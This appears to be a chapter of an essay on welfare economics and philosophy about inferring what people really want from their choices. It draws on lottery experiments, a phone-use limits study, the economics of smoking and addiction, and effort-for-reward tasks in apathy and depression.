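max over x in X of u(F(· | x, I))

Here X is the set of available actions and I is the person's information. F gives the probability of each consequence if she takes action x, and u ranks these prospects by her own objectives. A characterization failure occurs when she misunderstands X or F, for example by overlooking an option or misreading the odds. A judgment failure occurs when she ranks the prospects by something other than u. An optimization failure occurs when she understands her options and ranks them by u, but still does not find or choose the best one.

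A mistaken belief is a characterization failure, as when the man thinks exercise does nothing for his health. Weak motivation is harder to classify. When he stays on the sofa, we could say that he ranks the options wrongly that evening, which is a judgment failure, or that he ranks them correctly but fails to act on the ranking, which is an optimization failure. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a judgment failure in a person who has the facts right, so they look for characterization and optimization failures.

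They worry more about false alarms than about missed errors. An observer uses these tests to decide which choices to disregard when judging someone's welfare. If one test misses a bad choice, another may catch it, but a test that wrongly flags a good choice gives a planner a reason to overrule that choice.

### What people understood

The main experiment had 999 American participants, who each made 20 choices between bags of coloured tickets. In some choices, the options were a sure amount and a chance of $30. In others, the experimenters divided the chance of receiving each amount by five. The sure amount was $1 above the lottery's average payout as often as it was $1 below, so someone who cared only about the average would take the safer option half the time. When a sure amount was available, participants took it 74 per cent of the time. Such caution is puzzling, because a few dollars hardly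 affect anyone's wealth. When the chances were lower, participants took the safer option 15 percentage points less often, which is the common ratio effect.

To test whether misunderstanding explained these patterns, Bernheim and colleagues asked participants to fill in a table for each option, giving the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid. Two-thirds of the participants did this just before each choice, and they filled in 11 per cent of the lottery tables incorrectly. Participants were more cautious when their tables were correct, taking the sure amount 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when the tables contained errors. The common ratio effect was also larger, at 15 points compared with 8. By this test, neither pattern results from misunderstanding.

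To check whether the test had missed other errors, the researchers used choices that had a right answer. They created a riskless version of each lottery. For example, instead of offering an 80 per cent chance of $30, a bag paid 0.8 × $30 whichever ticket was drawn. Participants only had to work out that this was $24 and compare it with $23.

Participants got 11 per cent of these riskless choices wrong. They chose correctly 97 per cent of the time when their tables were correct but only 65 per cent of the time when the tables contained errors, so the tables were informative. Yet about a quarter of the wrong choices came with a correct table. Some participants may have distrusted their own arithmetic and chosen the option that required none.

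Bernheim and colleagues expect the test to miss even more errors with real lotteries, because there is more to misunderstand. They found that in 6 per cent of the cases they could compare, a participant chose a lottery over the larger of two sure amounts but chose the smaller amount over the same lottery. In three-quarters of these cases the tables were correct. Asking more questions might not help. For example, if the experimenters required everyone to state a lottery's average payout, they would wrongly flag people who don't use the average when they choose.

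### What low confidence means

Another approach is to ask people how confident they are in a choice and treat low confidence as a sign that they may have chosen badly. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. To keep the tables from affecting these ratings, the researchers used only the one-third of participants who filled in all their tables at the end.

Participants took the safer option less often when they were less confident, which is the opposite of what should happen if caution were an error. They took it 43 per cent of the time when their confidence was below 50, compared with 78 per cent for their other choices. The common ratio effect was reversed among the low-confidence choices, at −15 points, compared with 19 points for the others. Taken at face value, this test implies that people who take risks and choose consistently are the ones making errors.

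A simpler explanation is that people say they lack confidence when they have taken a gamble that might not pay off. Bernheim and colleagues investigated this by describing eight reasons for low confidence to 600 new participants, with examples about a man called Chris who is choosing between two social events. Four of the reasons, such as not having thought carefully about what he wants, imply that Chris might have chosen badly, while the others, such as being almost indifferent between the events, do not. After a short quiz, which 83 per cent passed, participants rated how far each reason explained their own low confidence.

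For lottery choices, reasons that implied a bad choice got the top rating 22 per cent of the time, and other reasons got it 87 per cent of the time (the total exceeds 100 because of ties). The reason that most often got the top rating, in half of the cases, was that the chosen option was risky. For riskless choices, reasons that implied a bad choice got the top rating 52 per cent of the time, so a low rating means different things in different tasks.

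The researchers then asked participants more precisely how certain they were that an option was their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. The share of top ratings for reasons that implied a bad choice rose, but only to 38 per cent. These results rely on people's accounts of their own doubts, which may be inaccurate. But someone who dismisses those accounts can't rule out the innocent explanations for low confidence, so they still have no good grounds for treating it as evidence of error.

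### The same pattern without any risk

The third method is to look for the same pattern in a setting where it is certainly an error. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value riskless payments that he had broken up to look like lotteries. The riskless version of a 10 per cent chance of $25, for example, would pay 10 per cent of $25 for certain. Participants made the same apparent errors with both, often to the same degree. They seemed to misjudge probabilities and to weigh losses more heavily than gains even when valuing the riskless payments, which involved no probabilities and no risk of loss. Those who made these errors most with the riskless payments also tended to make them most with lotteries.

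Oprea concludes that much of what economists have interpreted as attitudes to risk consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to evaluate. If he is right, an observer should not treat these mistakes as evidence of what people want, and policy should not cater to them.

Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment at first seemed to support him. Participants who filled in their tables at the end took the sure amount in 76 per cent of lottery choices. In the riskless versions, they took the corresponding option 64 per cent of the time, although it was the better one only half the time. The common ratio effect was 17 points with lotteries, and there was a similar effect of 14 points in the riskless choices. By this method, both patterns are errors, the opposite of what the confidence ratings implied.

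However, the riskless tasks have to resemble lotteries for the comparison to work, so some people may mistake them for lotteries. Someone who does will apply her ordinary attitude to risk to a task that involves none. The pattern will then appear in both kinds of task, but this is no reason to think she chooses badly between real lotteries.

The researchers could identify these people from the tables. In 12 per cent of riskless tasks, participants who filled in a table before choosing wrote that an option could pay different amounts. The researchers also ran new experiments with prominent reminders that the riskless tasks involved no risk. One of these, with 1,200 people, followed Oprea's format more closely. Lotteries and riskless tasks looked identical on the screen, but in the riskless tasks participants received the total value of all the tickets divided by 100.

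The table shows how often participants took the safer option, or its riskless counterpart, when it required no calculation. The effect columns show how many percentage points higher this rate was than in the scaled-down tasks. Someone who always maximized the average payout would score 50 per cent, with an effect of 0.

| | Safer option, lotteries | Effect, lotteries | Safer option, riskless | Effect, riskless |
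|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables filled in at the end | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
| Tables filled in before each choice | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| Of these, riskless tasks taken for lotteries | – | – | 71% | 23 |
| Of these, riskless tasks not taken for lotteries | – | – | 53% | 4 |
| Reminders of no risk | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 |
| Closer to Oprea's format | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 |
| Closer to Oprea's format, with reminders | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |

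Once participants recognized that the riskless tasks involved no risk, most of the pattern disappeared from those tasks, but it remained strong in their choices between lotteries. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that confusion about the riskless tasks is the main reason for the similarity between the two sets of choices.

### Oprea's reply

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: Comment*, reached a similar conclusion from Oprea's data. They found that the similarity came from the 75 per cent of his participants who got at least one comprehension question wrong.

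Oprea replied that people who answered quiz questions wrongly may have been inattentive, and that inattentive people would take the same shortcuts with lotteries as with riskless payments. He added that participants received feedback on their answers and improved as the quiz went on, so they probably understood the tasks by the time they made their choices.

Bernheim and colleagues tested both arguments on their own participants. In the experiment closest to Oprea's, people who made no quiz errors showed stronger patterns with lotteries than everyone else. They took the sure amount 81 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent, and their common ratio effect was 16 points, compared with 10. Their patterns should have been weaker if wrong answers identified people who take shortcuts everywhere. With riskless payments, the people who made no errors showed neither pattern. In Oprea's data,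 by contrast, people who made quiz errors showed somewhat stronger lottery patterns. Participants in Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment who got quiz questions wrong were still more likely to misread the riskless tasks after receiving feedback.

Oprea is right that people find these tasks hard. In the experiment closest to his, participants got about 30 per cent of the riskless choices wrong, and reminders reduced the error rate only slightly. But with the reminders, the errors no longer formed the pattern found with lotteries. Bernheim and colleagues cannot explain why the common ratio effect was so small in this format even without reminders. They also tested only two of the patterns that economists find in choices between lotteries, so their results do not show whether confusion explains Oprea's findings about losses.

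The evidence is against the idea that people make the same arithmetical errors when they value a lottery as when they work out a riskless payment. In one experiment, 82 per cent of participants said they had done calculations for the riskless tasks, but only 48 per cent said so for the lotteries. Those who calculated in the riskless tasks showed only weak patterns there, but the patterns in lottery choices were as strong as ever. Calculation errors were also rare and did not favour either option. The remaining riskless pattern seems to come partly from people's dislike of relying on their own sums. In a further experiment, participants were more likely to miss the better option when it was the one they had to calculate.

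This removes one argument for calling the lottery choices errors, but it does not establish that they were good. An observer can find out whether the woman who took the sure $23 and then the 16 per cent chance of $30 had read the odds correctly. If she had, she may still have chosen badly in a way that the tables do not show. If she says she is unsure about the second choice, she may only mean that she will probably win nothing. The observer could show her the independence axiom beside her two choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, and she might revise one of them. He would then know what she prefers after seeing the rule, but not whether she had preferred it all along.

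## Phone users who want to use their phones less

Many people who spend their evenings on their phones already think they should have stopped earlier, whereas someone who breaks the independence axiom may not know it until an experimenter shows her the rule. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied 1,933 American adults with Android phones, recruited in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. More than half said they used their phones too much, while 42 per cent said they used them the right amount. An app installed for the study recorded an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the researchers group together as social media.

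### A temporary payment and a self-set limit

The researchers randomly chose a quarter of the participants to receive a bonus for cutting their social media use during one three-week period. The bonus paid $50 for every hour they took off their daily average, or $2.50 for each hour of use avoided, and they learned about it three weeks in advance. During the bonus period, they used social media 56 minutes a day less than participants without the bonus, a 39 per cent reduction. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

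A separate random draw let 60 per cent of participants set a daily time limit for each app, though nobody paid them to do so. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when the time ran out. Some participants could then extend their time at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it at all. At some point 89 per cent set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks. Access to the limits reduced social media use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

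Participants also predicted their own phone use and could earn a small reward for accuracy. Those with neither treatment exceeded their predictions by an average of 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, even though they had just seen their recent use in the surveys.

### Separating habit, misprediction and temptation

Habit, misprediction and temptation could each keep someone on her phone for longer than she planned. The bonus isolates habit, because once the payments end, the two groups differ only in how much they have recently used the apps. Comparing predictions with actual use shows how far people misjudge their own use. The limits are meant to measure temptation, since someone who always did what she planned would gain nothing from one.

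The researchers also use the bonus to express temptation in dollars. If $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes a day, and the effect is proportional to the payment, a one-hour cut would take about $2.68 an hour. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. A charge of 2.68 × 24.3/60, or $1.09, for each hour of use would have had the same effect, and the researchers take this as the strength of temptation. By the same calculation, the error in people's predictions corresponds to $0.27 an hour, so participants foresaw about three-quarters of the temptation. Most of the gap between their plans and their behavior therefore does not come from mistaken beliefs about themselves.

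Habit increases the long-run effect of temptation. In Allcott and colleagues' model, each extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes to daily use in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. For someone whose use is steady, these carry-over effects add up to about 0.49 minutes per minute of use. Removing temptation for good would then reduce use by 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day. From this, they conclude that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

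The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the twelve weeks, which does not fit this part of the model. If the limits gradually weakened people's habits, their effect should have grown. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. Participants also differed widely from the average. The researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for about a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

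The 31 per cent figure also depends on an assumption that neither treatment tests. In the model, a person planning ahead values x hours of phone use at u(x), but when the time comes she acts as though the value were u(x) + γx, where γ is the strength of temptation. The researchers treat u(x) as what she wants and γ as a failing. Someone could instead treat u(x) + γx as what she wants and say she undervalues each hour by γ when she plans. Both descriptions predict the same phone use, limits and willingness to pay for those limits.

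The two interpretations have opposite implications for welfare. Leaving habit aside, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs the average participant about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. If her judgement in the moment is the right one, then by the same calculation an effective limit costs her the same amount by keeping her from something she values. An observer who calls the extra use a self-control problem is making a normative assumption that her earlier judgement is the correct one.

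### The rational addict

In one well-known economic theory, heavy use expresses a stable preference. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argues that even strong addictions are usually rational. Its addict knows that consuming more today will make her want more tomorrow and leave her worse off later, but she does it because the pleasure outweighs both the price and the later harm. Becker and Murphy use this theory to explain familiar features of addiction, such as binges and the tendency to quit strong addictions abruptly. They also predict that addicts respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones.

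On this theory, someone who spends two and a half hours a day on social media does so because she prefers to. The lasting effect of the bonus is not evidence against the theory, because a rational person can form habits. For example, she may put work into online friendships that make the apps more valuable to her later.

Other findings from the phone experiment fit the theory less well. A rational addict who knows a bonus is coming should cut down early, because a weaker habit makes the bonus easier to earn. Participants predicted the lasting effects of the bonus well, yet in the second half of the waiting period they cut their use by only 12 per cent of the amount the model predicts for fully forward-looking people. A rational addict should also have no interest in limits. *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) distinguishes aids that make going without a cigarette less unpleasant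 from devices that make smoking less attractive. A phone limit is of the second kind, like a promise to tear up a dollar bill for each cigarette over a daily limit. Anyone who wants to quit might use the first kind, but the second is useful only to someone who expects to act against her present wishes.

Smokers do seem to look ahead. American states often enacted increases in cigarette tax a month or more before they took effect, and Gruber and Köszegi studied how smoking changed in between. Using birth records that covered about four million mothers a year, they found that mothers smoked less once an increase had been enacted, even before the price went up. Cigarette sales rose over the same period, as we would expect if people were stocking up.

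This result rules out theories in which smokers ignore the future, but it does not show that they are rational addicts. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which smokers give extra weight to the present, as Alice does when she passes the donut store. Such a smoker also cuts down when she hears of a coming tax, because she expects to smoke less later and wants to make that easier. The two models differ in how strongly smokers should respond to nearer and more distant taxes, but the data were too imprecise to measure this.

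The policy conclusions are nevertheless very different. If smokers are rational addicts, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people. Gruber notes in *smoking internalities* that the best tax might then be below its 1995 level. In the second model, the tax should also cover part of the harm that smokers do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at $30.45 a pack in lost years of life. A smoker who counts everything after the current month at nine-tenths of its value overlooks about $3 of it. The best tax is lower than $3 because a smoker who knows her weakness already holds back somewhat, but Gruber and Köszegi estimate that it is at least $1 a pack higher than in the rational model. The average cigarette tax at the time was 65 cents.

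Evidence about smokers' intentions favours the second model. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that failed attempts to quit are weaker evidence, since a rational smoker might try several times, hoping to find an easy moment.

### Why should the wish to stop count for more?

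To calculate a cigarette tax, Gruber and Köszegi had to decide which of a smoker's preferences to satisfy. They chose her long-run preferences, because she would follow these if she voted today on a tax that began tomorrow. She would follow different preferences if she voted on whether to tax the cigarette in her hand, so the result depends on when the vote is held.

They also show that a small tax does not require this choice, if their second model is right and the government returns the revenue to smokers. By today's standards, someone who is smoking as much as she wants today loses almost nothing if she smokes slightly less, and gains noticeably if she also smokes less on every later day. A small permanent tax therefore makes her better off by her own judgement at every point in her life. A larger tax can make today's loss too big, and then her judgements at different times conflict.

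In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested another way to choose between conflicting wishes. People have first-order desires for things such as drugs, and higher-order desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he does not identify with. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. By this standard, two people who both scroll until midnight can differ in what they really want, and a screen-time limit would serve only the one who wants not to act on her urge to scroll.

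Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected that a higher-order desire is still only a desire, and that being about other desires gives it no special authority. For example, a man whose parents taught him that idleness is shameful may wish he had no desire to play cards, even though he enjoys the games and they do him no harm. Frankfurt held that a person settles the matter by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. This answer is less helpful for a phone user who resolves every Sunday to cut down and decides every Tuesday evening that she deserves a rest, because she has not made such a commitment.

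A defender of long-run plans could say that people take more into account when they plan. On Tuesday the phone user considers one evening, while on Sunday she can see that a hundred such evenings will leave her short of sleep, much as DesRoches's Joe can consider his hundred lunches together. Each evening's extra use also goes against what she wanted for that evening on all the earlier ones.

Robert Sugden replies that regret and resolutions do not show that the planning self is the true one. A resolution is one more choice made at a particular time, in a particular state of mind. On Sunday the phone user may overlook how lonely or tired she will be on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning she feels the lack of sleep but no longer the pleasure of scrolling, so her regret may be as one-sided as her choice to scroll.

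There is evidence that passing states of mind also affect plans. Infante and colleagues point out that in Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, people choosing for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even when the snack would be delivered at the same time. People's judgements of their lives as a whole also depend on what they happen to be thinking about. A survey about phone addiction draws attention to the downsides of phone use, which could make people want to cut down more than they otherwise would.

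Sugden's reply is a good reason not to trust a resolution just because someone made it in advance, but it does not show that the choice made at midnight is any better. The phone experiment also recorded more than a single resolution. Participants could raise or remove the next day's limits whenever they liked, including on evenings when a limit had just closed an app, and most kept binding limits for weeks. This suggests that their wish to use their phones less was fairly stable across moods, though it was always a wish about the next day.

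The two judgements can also be compared by how people fare when they follow their plans. Both treatments reduced the signs of addiction that participants reported, such as using the phone for longer than they intended. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people found it easier to concentrate. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. On all the survey measures combined, the benefits were two to three times larger for people who had wanted to cut down or had shown more signs of addiction at the start. These results modestly support the plans of people who complain about their phone use, and give much less reason to restrict everyone else's use. They also rely on people's survey answers, which may be biased in the same way as their plans.

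### What people will pay for a limit

After participants had used the limits for three weeks, the researchers asked them to choose between keeping the feature for another three weeks and receiving various amounts of money. As in the light bulb experiment, they carried out a random selection of the choices. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58 per cent would give up some money, and 20 per cent would give up more than $10.

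It is hard to explain why rational addicts would pay to restrict themselves, unless they do so for some reason other than temptation. Carrera and colleagues have shown that people sometimes accept such restrictions because they are confused or want to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues answer that their participants kept setting limits over twelve weeks, and that those who valued the limits more tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This is good evidence that many of them expected to act against their plans.

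The $4.20 that people would pay for the limit does not show that their plans were right. They make that choice while planning, and they would pay the same amount if they were undervaluing their evenings on the phone. Their later behavior suggests that they wanted more phone time than they had planned. Based on their use before the experiment, obeying the limits would have cut use by about 53 minutes a day. Use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people extended their time. Anyone who counts the payment as evidence of what people want has to explain why the extensions are not evidence too.

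The 42 per cent who would pay nothing are also hard to interpret. Some are probably content with how they use their phones, since a third of all participants said at the start that they had no interest in limits. Others may stick to their plans without help, underestimate how much they will be tempted, or rely on the free limits that come with their phones. A refusal to pay therefore does not rule out a self-control problem, though an observer cannot assume that someone has one just because the average participant does.

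In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) draw a similar conclusion and favour tools that people choose for themselves over uniform restrictions on adults. The brief reuses the data from 2020, so it is not a replication, and the researchers note that short videos have become far more popular since then. They also say that their surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and that merely offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect. A smaller, earlier experiment by Ruru Hoong (2021) compared people's predicted and ideal phone use with their actual use and also found signs of substantial self-control problems.

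Recent work has focused more on how strict limits should be. According to *SwitchTube* (2026), which presents a prototype for controlling one's own use of online video, stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, whereas Apple's built-in limits are easy to ignore. But a limit that nobody can lift may stop someone from answering a friend in trouble. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest a short delay as a compromise, and they are working with two other economists to analyse the different waiting times from their experiment. If the urge to continue fades quickly, someone who has to wait two minutes for more time will be less tempted when they decide whether to continue.

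A delay would also give an observer better evidence than a payment would. If a user puts the phone down during the wait, the urge was probably brief. If she waits twenty minutes and then goes back to a conversation, she probably has a reason for continuing that her plan did not allow for. The observer must still assume that the calmer choice is the better guide to what she wants, but she makes that choice on the same evening, knowing what she would give up.

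Some people who say they want to use social media less may not be tempted by it. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that social media appears to benefit users when considered in isolation, but that its overall effect on welfare is negative once harm to non-users is included. A student may wish that nobody in her class used Instagram and still prefer using it to being left out. Her choice reflects neither a mistake nor weak motivation. She might pay nothing for a limit on her own phone but vote for one that applied to the whole class.

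## Patients who care but do not act

Unlike the phone users, who kept doing something they wanted to do less, people with apathy or depression often stop doing things they say still matter to them. A depressed father may say he wants to hear his daughter play in her school concert, then stay in bed that evening. An observer who goes only by his choices will conclude that he preferred to stay in bed.

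In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), the philosopher Michael Stocker argued that people like the father may mean what they say. He held that tiredness, illness, apathy and despair can weaken a person's desire for something without changing his view of its worth. Many philosophers had assumed that people want whatever they believe to be good, and want it more the better they think it is. Someone whose desire has weakened in this way may see clearly all the good he is failing to pursue, which makes his condition worse. Stocker also described a politician who once worked to relieve suffering around the world and now cares only about his family and friends. He knows how much he could still do for strangers but no longer wants to.

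A follower of Hume can reply that the father still has the desire, as a calm passion too weak to overcome his exhaustion. On this view, what a person wants depends partly on what they would do in other circumstances. The father would go if the concert were in the next room, or if his daughter were in danger. Michael Smith defends a Humean theory of motivation in *The Moral Problem* (1994), but he concedes more to Stocker, accepting that depression can remove a desire and leave only the judgement that the thing is worth pursuing.

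If Smith is right about the father, hearing his daughter play is no longer one of his ultimate ends, because he no longer wants it and only believes he ought to. If his desire is instead just weak, he should act on it once the effort is small enough or the stakes are high enough. Psychologists test something similar, with much smaller stakes, by asking people to work for rewards.

### Wanting and liking

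The 2024 review *From movement to motivation* defines apathy as a loss of enthusiasm that often shows as less motivation to pursue goals, and anhedonia as diminished interest or pleasure in activities a person used to enjoy. A person can lose either interest or pleasure without losing the other. In *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009) distinguish "liking" a reward (enjoying it) from "wanting" it (being motivated to pursue it).

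Their evidence for the distinction comes from rodents. Animals with depleted dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still show pleasure in natural rewards and still eat food that is easy to get. But if the depletion is in the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation, they become less willing to work. When they can choose between a small reward for little or no work and a larger one for more work, they consistently take the small one.

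Depressed people may be in a similar position. Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, cite several studies in which depressed people's pleasure in the moment was relatively well preserved. Treadway and Zald (2011), in *Reconsidering anhedonia in depression*, introduced the term "decisional anhedonia" for the influence of anhedonia on choices about rewards.

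"Wanting" in this sense is the pull that a reward exerts on behaviour, so it is not the same as having an end. Frankfurt's unwilling addict feels a strong pull towards a drug he wishes he did not want, while the father feels hardly any pull towards the concert he values.

### Button presses for dollars

Treadway and colleagues adapted the rodent experiments for people. In each round, a participant chose between an easy and a hard task. The easy one required 30 button presses in 7 seconds with the index finger of the dominant hand and could win $1. The hard one required 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand and could win between $1.24 and $4.30. Before choosing, participants saw the prize for the hard task and the chance (12, 50 or 88 per cent) that a completed task would pay.

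The researchers first tested 61 people, chosen from 324 students to cover a wide range of anhedonia scores. Those with more anhedonia chose the hard task less often. Inability does not explain this, because everyone completed at least 96 per cent of the tasks they attempted. But the session lasted 20 minutes and hard rounds took about twice as long as easy ones, so someone who chose the easy task may have been trying to fit in more rounds.

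In *Effort-based decision-making in major depressive disorder*, Treadway, Bossaller and colleagues (2012) compared depressed patients with healthy people. The patients were less willing to work for rewards, and their choices depended less on how large and how likely the rewards were. Patients who had been depressed for longer did worse on the task.

The design makes these results hard to interpret. As Valton and colleagues point out, the task never offers a large reward for little effort or a small reward for a lot. A patient who avoids the hard task may either care less about the money or find the pressing more unpleasant. The researchers also did not adjust the task to each person's strength, and many participants in later studies were taking antidepressants, which can dull the brain's response to rewards.

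### Squeezing for apples

A newer task varies reward and effort separately. Participants see a tree with some apples on it and a mark showing how hard they must squeeze a handgrip to collect them. The required force is a percentage of each person's hardest squeeze. Participants accept or refuse each offer.

Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease*, used this task with 32 healthy people and 39 patients, 21 of whom were classed as apathetic using a standard interview. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and apathy is common among patients. Each tree had between 1 and 15 apples, worth a penny each, and the required force ranged from 10 to 80 per cent of the person's maximum. Participants considered 180 offers. If they refused one, they had to wait as long as the squeeze would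 have taken, so refusing saved effort but no time. Patients did the task twice, once on their usual dopamine medication and once after going without it overnight.

On medication, the apathetic patients accepted 10 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients and 15 points fewer than the healthy participants. The difference came mainly from offers of few apples, especially when little effort was required. When the reward was large enough, apathetic patients accepted as readily as the others, even if they had to squeeze hard. The Humean reply would predict this pattern for a weak desire. However, a desire for pennies is very different from a father's love for his daughter, and refusing to squeeze for a penny is not obviously a failing.

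Depression had a different effect in *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (Costello, Yamamori and colleagues, 2025). The study included 62 people with Parkinson's disease, half of whom were depressed, 34 people with depression alone and 29 healthy people. Participants with both conditions responded less to the number of apples than any other group. The groups did not differ significantly in how much effort put them off, but some estimates of this were too imprecise to rule out large differences.

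Valton and colleagues studied depression in people who did not have Parkinson's disease and were taking no medication. They compared 41 currently depressed people, 46 who had recovered, 36 healthy people with a depressed parent, sibling or child, and 57 healthy people without one. Together, the two groups with a history of depression accepted 0.38 standard deviations fewer offers than the two healthy groups. They were less inclined to accept offers of any kind, but larger rewards and harder squeezes affected their choices about as much as they affected everyone else's.

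One explanation Valton and colleagues consider is that these participants doubted they could manage the squeeze, although they succeeded as often as other people. If so, they were wrong about their own ability, and their motivation may have been sound.

The wider evidence is also mixed. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* (2024) lists seven studies in which depressed people were less willing to make a physical effort, and others that found no such difference. Results for mental effort are similarly divided. *Physical- and Cognitive-Effort-Based Decision-Making in Depression* tested 44 depressed people and found that those with worse anhedonia were less motivated to make physical efforts but not mental ones. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* (2023) studied people who were not recruited as patients, and found no difference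 between those with high and low anhedonia in how hard they worked for larger rewards.

### When only the product counts

Even a perfectly consistent set of results would leave a problem with inferring how much patients care. In the noisy choice formula, the probability that someone accepts an offer is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · D))

where D is how much more she values accepting than refusing. If β is 1 and D is 2, the probability is about 0.88. If β is 2 and D is 1, it is the same. The first person cares twice as much about the offer as the second, but her choices follow her values half as reliably. Nothing in how often they accept shows which is which.

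More offers do not help us separate the size of a person's values from β. If we double all the values and halve β, their products stay the same, and so does every probability.

Watching someone in new surroundings does not help either, although it can resolve other ambiguities about rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing the environments in which an expert's behaviour will be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with, but they assume that the observer already knows the constant that plays the role of β. They show that if the observer has the wrong value, their results still hold with an additional error.

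A robot that only has to rank its options can often do without this information, but it is the main question in the father's case. If apathy lowers his β, he may care about the concert as much as any other parent but act on that care less reliably. If his β is normal, the same attendance means he cares less.

### How much grip an apple is worth

Comparing how a person responds to rewards with how she responds to effort removes part of the ambiguity. Suppose an offer has R apples and requires E tenths of her maximum grip. Let v be the value she puts on an apple, w the weight with which that value moves her, and c the cost to her of each tenth. The formula then gives

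log of the odds of accepting = β(w · v · R − c · E)

The experimenter can measure two numbers, βwv for apples and βc for effort, by varying R and E separately. Dividing the first by the second cancels β and leaves wv/c, which is how much effort an apple is worth to her. The table describes four invented people deciding whether to squeeze at half of their maximum grip.

| | β | Pull of an apple (w × v) | Cost of each tenth (c) | Accepts 9 apples | Accepts 3 apples | Indifferent at |
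|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 27% | 5 apples |
| Chooses less reliably | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 5 apples |
| Feels half the pull | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 44% | 15% | 10 apples |
| Finds effort twice as costly and chooses less reliably | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 44% | 15% | 10 apples |

The person who chooses less reliably has the same exchange rate as the healthy one, but her choices are closer to 50/50. The third person demands twice as many apples for the same squeeze, so an observer can tell that more than β has changed.

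But the last two people are indistinguishable. To conclude that a patient is less drawn to rewards, and does not simply find effort harder, an observer has to assume either that her β is normal or that she minds effort as much as other people do. Le Heron and colleagues have some evidence for the second assumption, because apathetic patients did not rate the squeezes as more demanding than other patients did, and they squeezed just as hard once they had accepted an offer. However, these ratings may not capture how much someone minds making a squeeze.

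The exchange rate also cannot separate w from v, so it does not show whether the third person values apples less or is weakly motivated. If apathy weakens the influence of every reward and drawback equally, it has the same effect as a lower β.

These ambiguities affect the studies of patients. The depressed patients whose choices depended less on the size and probability of the prize may have cared less about money, but a lower β would have had the same effect. In the apple task, people accept most offers, so a lower β would by itself reduce the number they accept. It would also explain Le Heron and colleagues' finding that apathetic patients responded less to effort than the others did.

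Costello and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, since a lower β should weaken responses to effort as well as to apples. They also tried adding a parameter for guessing, but a simpler model without it predicted choices best. Valton and colleagues could not estimate both of their effort terms well, so they set one to the same value for all participants when comparing patients with healthy people. This also fixes the scale for the other terms, so their conclusion depends partly on the fixed term really being the same for everyone.

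### Change under treatment

If a treatment restores someone's motivation, what she does afterwards may show what she cared about all along. When Le Heron and colleagues' patients took their dopamine medication, they accepted 6 per cent more offers, mainly those with high rewards and high effort. They also squeezed harder than they needed to. Both effects were similar in patients with and without apathy, and the medication did not remove the apathetic patients' tendency to refuse small rewards. Le Heron and colleagues conclude that a lack of dopamine probably does not fully explain apathy.

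Costello and colleagues found that medication increased response to rewards by 0.29 on their model's scale in patients without depression, but by only 0.03 in patients with depression. On medication, the two groups differed by 0.45. The depressed patients accepted fewer offers on medication than off it. These results give no sign that the drug revealed a hidden interest in the rewards among depressed patients. They may still have had that interest, since the drug may not act on whatever was blocking it.

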